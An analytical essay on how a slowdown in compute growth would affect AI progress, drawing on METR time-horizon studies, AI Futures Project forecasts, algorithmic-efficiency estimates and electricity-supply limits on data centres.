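Ability rises much more slowly than effective compute. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures ability by "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. The paper's fit implies that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by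 about eight. Two families are a small sample, and the largest models seemed to gain a little less than the fit predicts.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the rest of the growth in time horizons that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, algorithms supply 47% of the growth in effective compute on the central estimate (measured in logarithms, because the two factors multiply), and between about a third and nearly three-quarters across the range. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its *AI Futures Model* in 2025. In most of the model's simulations, software supplies more than half of the growth.

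It is even harder to isolate how much progress comes from better use of finished models. Epoch AI found that reasoning models jumped ahead of other models and have since improved two to three times as fast, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Within the same few months, developers started using more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning in training, so the data don't show how much each contributed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts large gains from better "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it plan and check long tasks. Such gains don't require a new training run, but a model that works for longer needs more chips for inference.

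### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Dividing AI progress into a share from compute and a share from better algorithms is misleading if finding better algorithms also depends on compute. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips could slow both the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that it would. They use a standard economic model of research:

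**rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A published estimate of this ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95, which means A grows almost as fast as E. If the growth rate of E halves, the long-run growth rate of A halves too.

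This version of the model leaves out human and AI researchers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes them by multiplying labour and compute, each raised to a power. If AI takes over 99% of research tasks and people concentrate on the remaining 1%, effective labour rises 100-fold. Research output then rises only 3.2-fold if labour's exponent is 0.25 (100^0.25), but 22-fold if it is 0.67. METR's range for labour's share of the two exponents is 0.12 to 0.35, which its author calls an educated guess, while the estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite is about 0.67. Much of the disagreement about whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips is over the size of this share.

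The most direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of how AI affects research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

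If ability could grow only in proportion to compute, Anthropic's pace could not have doubled in this way. But the finding is much weaker evidence that progress would continue with less compute, because both the AI assistants and the experiments they help design run on chips. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

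### From fourfold growth to twofold

Suppose a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year and will only double each year from now on. A hundredfold increase in compute takes 3.3 years at the old rate (ln 100 ÷ ln 4) and 6.6 years at the new one, so it comes 3.3 years later.

The delay is shorter for a hundredfold increase in effective compute, because better algorithms supply part of the increase. How much shorter depends on whether algorithmic progress slows along with growth in compute. The table assumes that algorithms initially improve threefold a year.

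| Hundredfold increase in | Compute grows fourfold | Compute grows twofold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 40 months | 80 months | 40 months |
| Effective compute, if algorithms keep their pace | 22 months | 31 months | 9 months |
| Effective compute, if algorithms slow in proportion | 22 months | 44 months | 22 months |

A more distant target suffers a longer delay. For a ten-thousandfold increase, every figure in the table doubles.

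Losing some compute once is much less serious than losing growth. A company that gave up half its chips but kept increasing its compute fourfold a year would stay six months behind its old path. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues from this that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American ones. That is a modest gap for a country with about a seventh of America's AI compute, though national totals are only a rough guide to what the leading developers use.

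### Forecasts with a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues turned their theory into a forecast by assuming that the growth of time horizons stays proportional to the growth of compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, the doubling time of the horizon would then rise from 7 months to 14. They based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

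On this path, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the progress it requires comes after compute growth slows.

Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added them to the model and let their number keep growing, halving the growth rate of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns matter much more. There are hints among the largest models in their sample that each further increase in compute helps a little less. If so, the compute slowdown delays AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

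The projection's starting trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, already looks slow. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project was citing a more recent doubling time of about four months. If AI improves faster before 2028, it will pass more of these milestones before the slowdown begins. There is also little sign of an early slowdown at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that the company expects power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 GW by the end of that year would require power to grow 2.5-fold a year, and better chips would raise the growth in compute to more than threefold a year.

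The AI Futures Project's model treats compute, researchers and experiments as separate inputs. In December 2025 the group moved its central estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those five years, and counting experiment compute as an input added about another. The largest change, which added two years, was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

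That estimate has since moved the other way. METR's figures imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), an outcome that had less than a 4% chance in the group's August model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

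METR's simpler model makes deliberately cautious assumptions, including a slowdown in compute growth. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, and more slowly every year after that. AI still automates 99% of AI research and development in 2032 in the median simulation. The date moves past 2036 only if new ideas quickly become harder to find and gains in ability also translate slowly into automation. Because every simulation includes the slowdown, the results don't show how much delay it causes.

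Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that forecasts like these rely too heavily on benchmarks. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. METR concedes that its index for Anthropic, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may overstate real improvement. Research may also include steps that have to happen in order. A July report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such steps could delay runaway progress even with millions of automated researchers.

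The disagreement affects how much a compute slowdown matters. If Lifland and colleagues are right, automated research will arrive before slower growth in compute can delay it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, though METR was not confident about this. If Naam is right, AI will still be some way from automating research when compute growth slows, and delays of several years become plausible.

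### Progress on a fixed supply

Even if AI's power supply stopped growing, the installed chips would keep running and their owners could replace them with more efficient ones. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, compute on the same power would eventually grow 1.4-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would take about 14 years, compared with a little over three at fourfold growth a year.

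Algorithms would improve too, although more and more slowly. If experiment compute never grew again, the research equation above gives:

**improvement after t years = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)**

Here g is the starting rate, which is ln 3, or 1.1, if efficiency triples each year. With METR's range for β of 0.3 to 1, algorithms would become between 6 and 26 times more efficient over five years, compared with 243 times if efficiency kept tripling every year. The range of 6 to 26 is probably too low because it leaves out any help from more numerous or more capable AI researchers.

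People could also do much more with today's models. The Semafor column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current abilities would support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped today. It adds that this would take more data centres, so a shortage of power or chips would still limit how many people benefit.

Growth in compute is likely to slow somewhat even without a crisis. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that much of the growth since 2022 came from switching existing chip factories to AI chips. It cites the conventional forecast that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030. Growth will then depend on how fast companies can build new factories. Second Thoughts expects this to slow AI progress but not stop it.

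### Seven years of doubling

Power sets a similar limit on the trend. AI's power was 30 GW at the end of 2025. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach 3,840 GW at the end of 2032, which is more than the world's average electricity generation in 2025 of 3,630 GW.

More careful assumptions hardly change the date. Allowing for average use of 60–80% of capacity delays it by four to nine months. If world generation grows by 3% a year in the meantime, AI would take about four months longer to overtake it.

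The trend would become hard to sustain long before then. World electricity demand grew by about 875 TWh in 2025, or 100 GW on average. If AI capacity keeps doubling every year, it will grow by 120 GW in 2028 and 240 GW in 2029. At 70% average use, the 2029 addition would need 168 GW, more than the world's total increase in 2025. So by the end of this decade, either electricity supply must grow much faster than it does now or AI's power capacity must stop doubling every year.

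In the IEA's forecast, the electricity used by AI-focused data centres grows much more slowly, by about 25% a year until 2030. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, compute could then grow 1.75-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold if power doubled every year.

### Whether AI could build its own power supply

Optimists reply that AI will make supply grow faster. AI that can do the work of engineers could design power plants and chip factories, and robots could build them, along with more robots. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project leave this out of their model but adjust for it by hand. Lifland moves his forecasts earlier to allow for AI automating chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He accepts that these have longer lead times than software, but thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference.

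In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead judged that faster production of computing hardware would make a long transition much less likely. The project defines a long transition as more than five years between AI that automates coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. These judgements are about computing hardware, and neither forecaster gives an estimate for electricity. Second Thoughts also treats robots as a possible turning point, which might favour China because it leads in making motors and batteries.

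Energy itself would not rule out very fast growth. Solar panels generate the energy used to make them in about a year, according to Fraunhofer ISE. At that rate, solar farms that put all their output into making more panels could double in about eight months, and doubling once a year would take 69% of their output. Even if panels took three years to generate that energy, the farms could double in about two years.

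Labour and land are harder to find. Dwarkesh Podcast gives a figure of 20,000 acres per steady gigawatt for sun-tracking panels, so matching today's world electricity generation would take an area about the size of Italy. It also gives a figure of 30,000 workers per gigawatt. If each gigawatt occupies them for a year, the seventh year of doubling would require about 58 million installers. Fixed panels would need several million workers and less than a third of the land. The optimistic case depends on robots because no country could train and hire people at that speed.

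Sceptics expect construction, materials and institutions to determine the pace. The long waits for transformers and turbines support this view, as does the pause in Texas, where better engineering would not have helped customers who lacked only the state's approval to connect.

The AI Futures Project has disputed a broader form of this argument. Its essay on AI as an "abnormal" technology quotes critics who say that safety rules already strongly limit the speed of high-stakes work, and who predict that AI will spread slowly there. Its reply includes the example of a hugely influential website that released an untested update. The example shows that companies sometimes ignore caution, but it has little bearing on electricity, because a company can reverse a bad website update within hours but needs land, fuel and a permit before it can start a power plant.

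The timing also favours the sceptics, at least for this decade. If automated researchers arrived at the end of 2027, a transformer ordered that day would arrive in the second half of 2030 at current lead times. By then, if AI's power use doubled every year, its annual increase would exceed the recent annual growth in the world's electricity supply. To sustain that pace, AI would have to shorten the lead times through new factories, faster permits and robots that can do an electrician's work. Growth in AI's power use will therefore probably slow around the end of the decade, even if the most aggressive forecasts of AI ability are correct. It could speed up again in the 2030s if robots become capable and numerous enough to build the supply.
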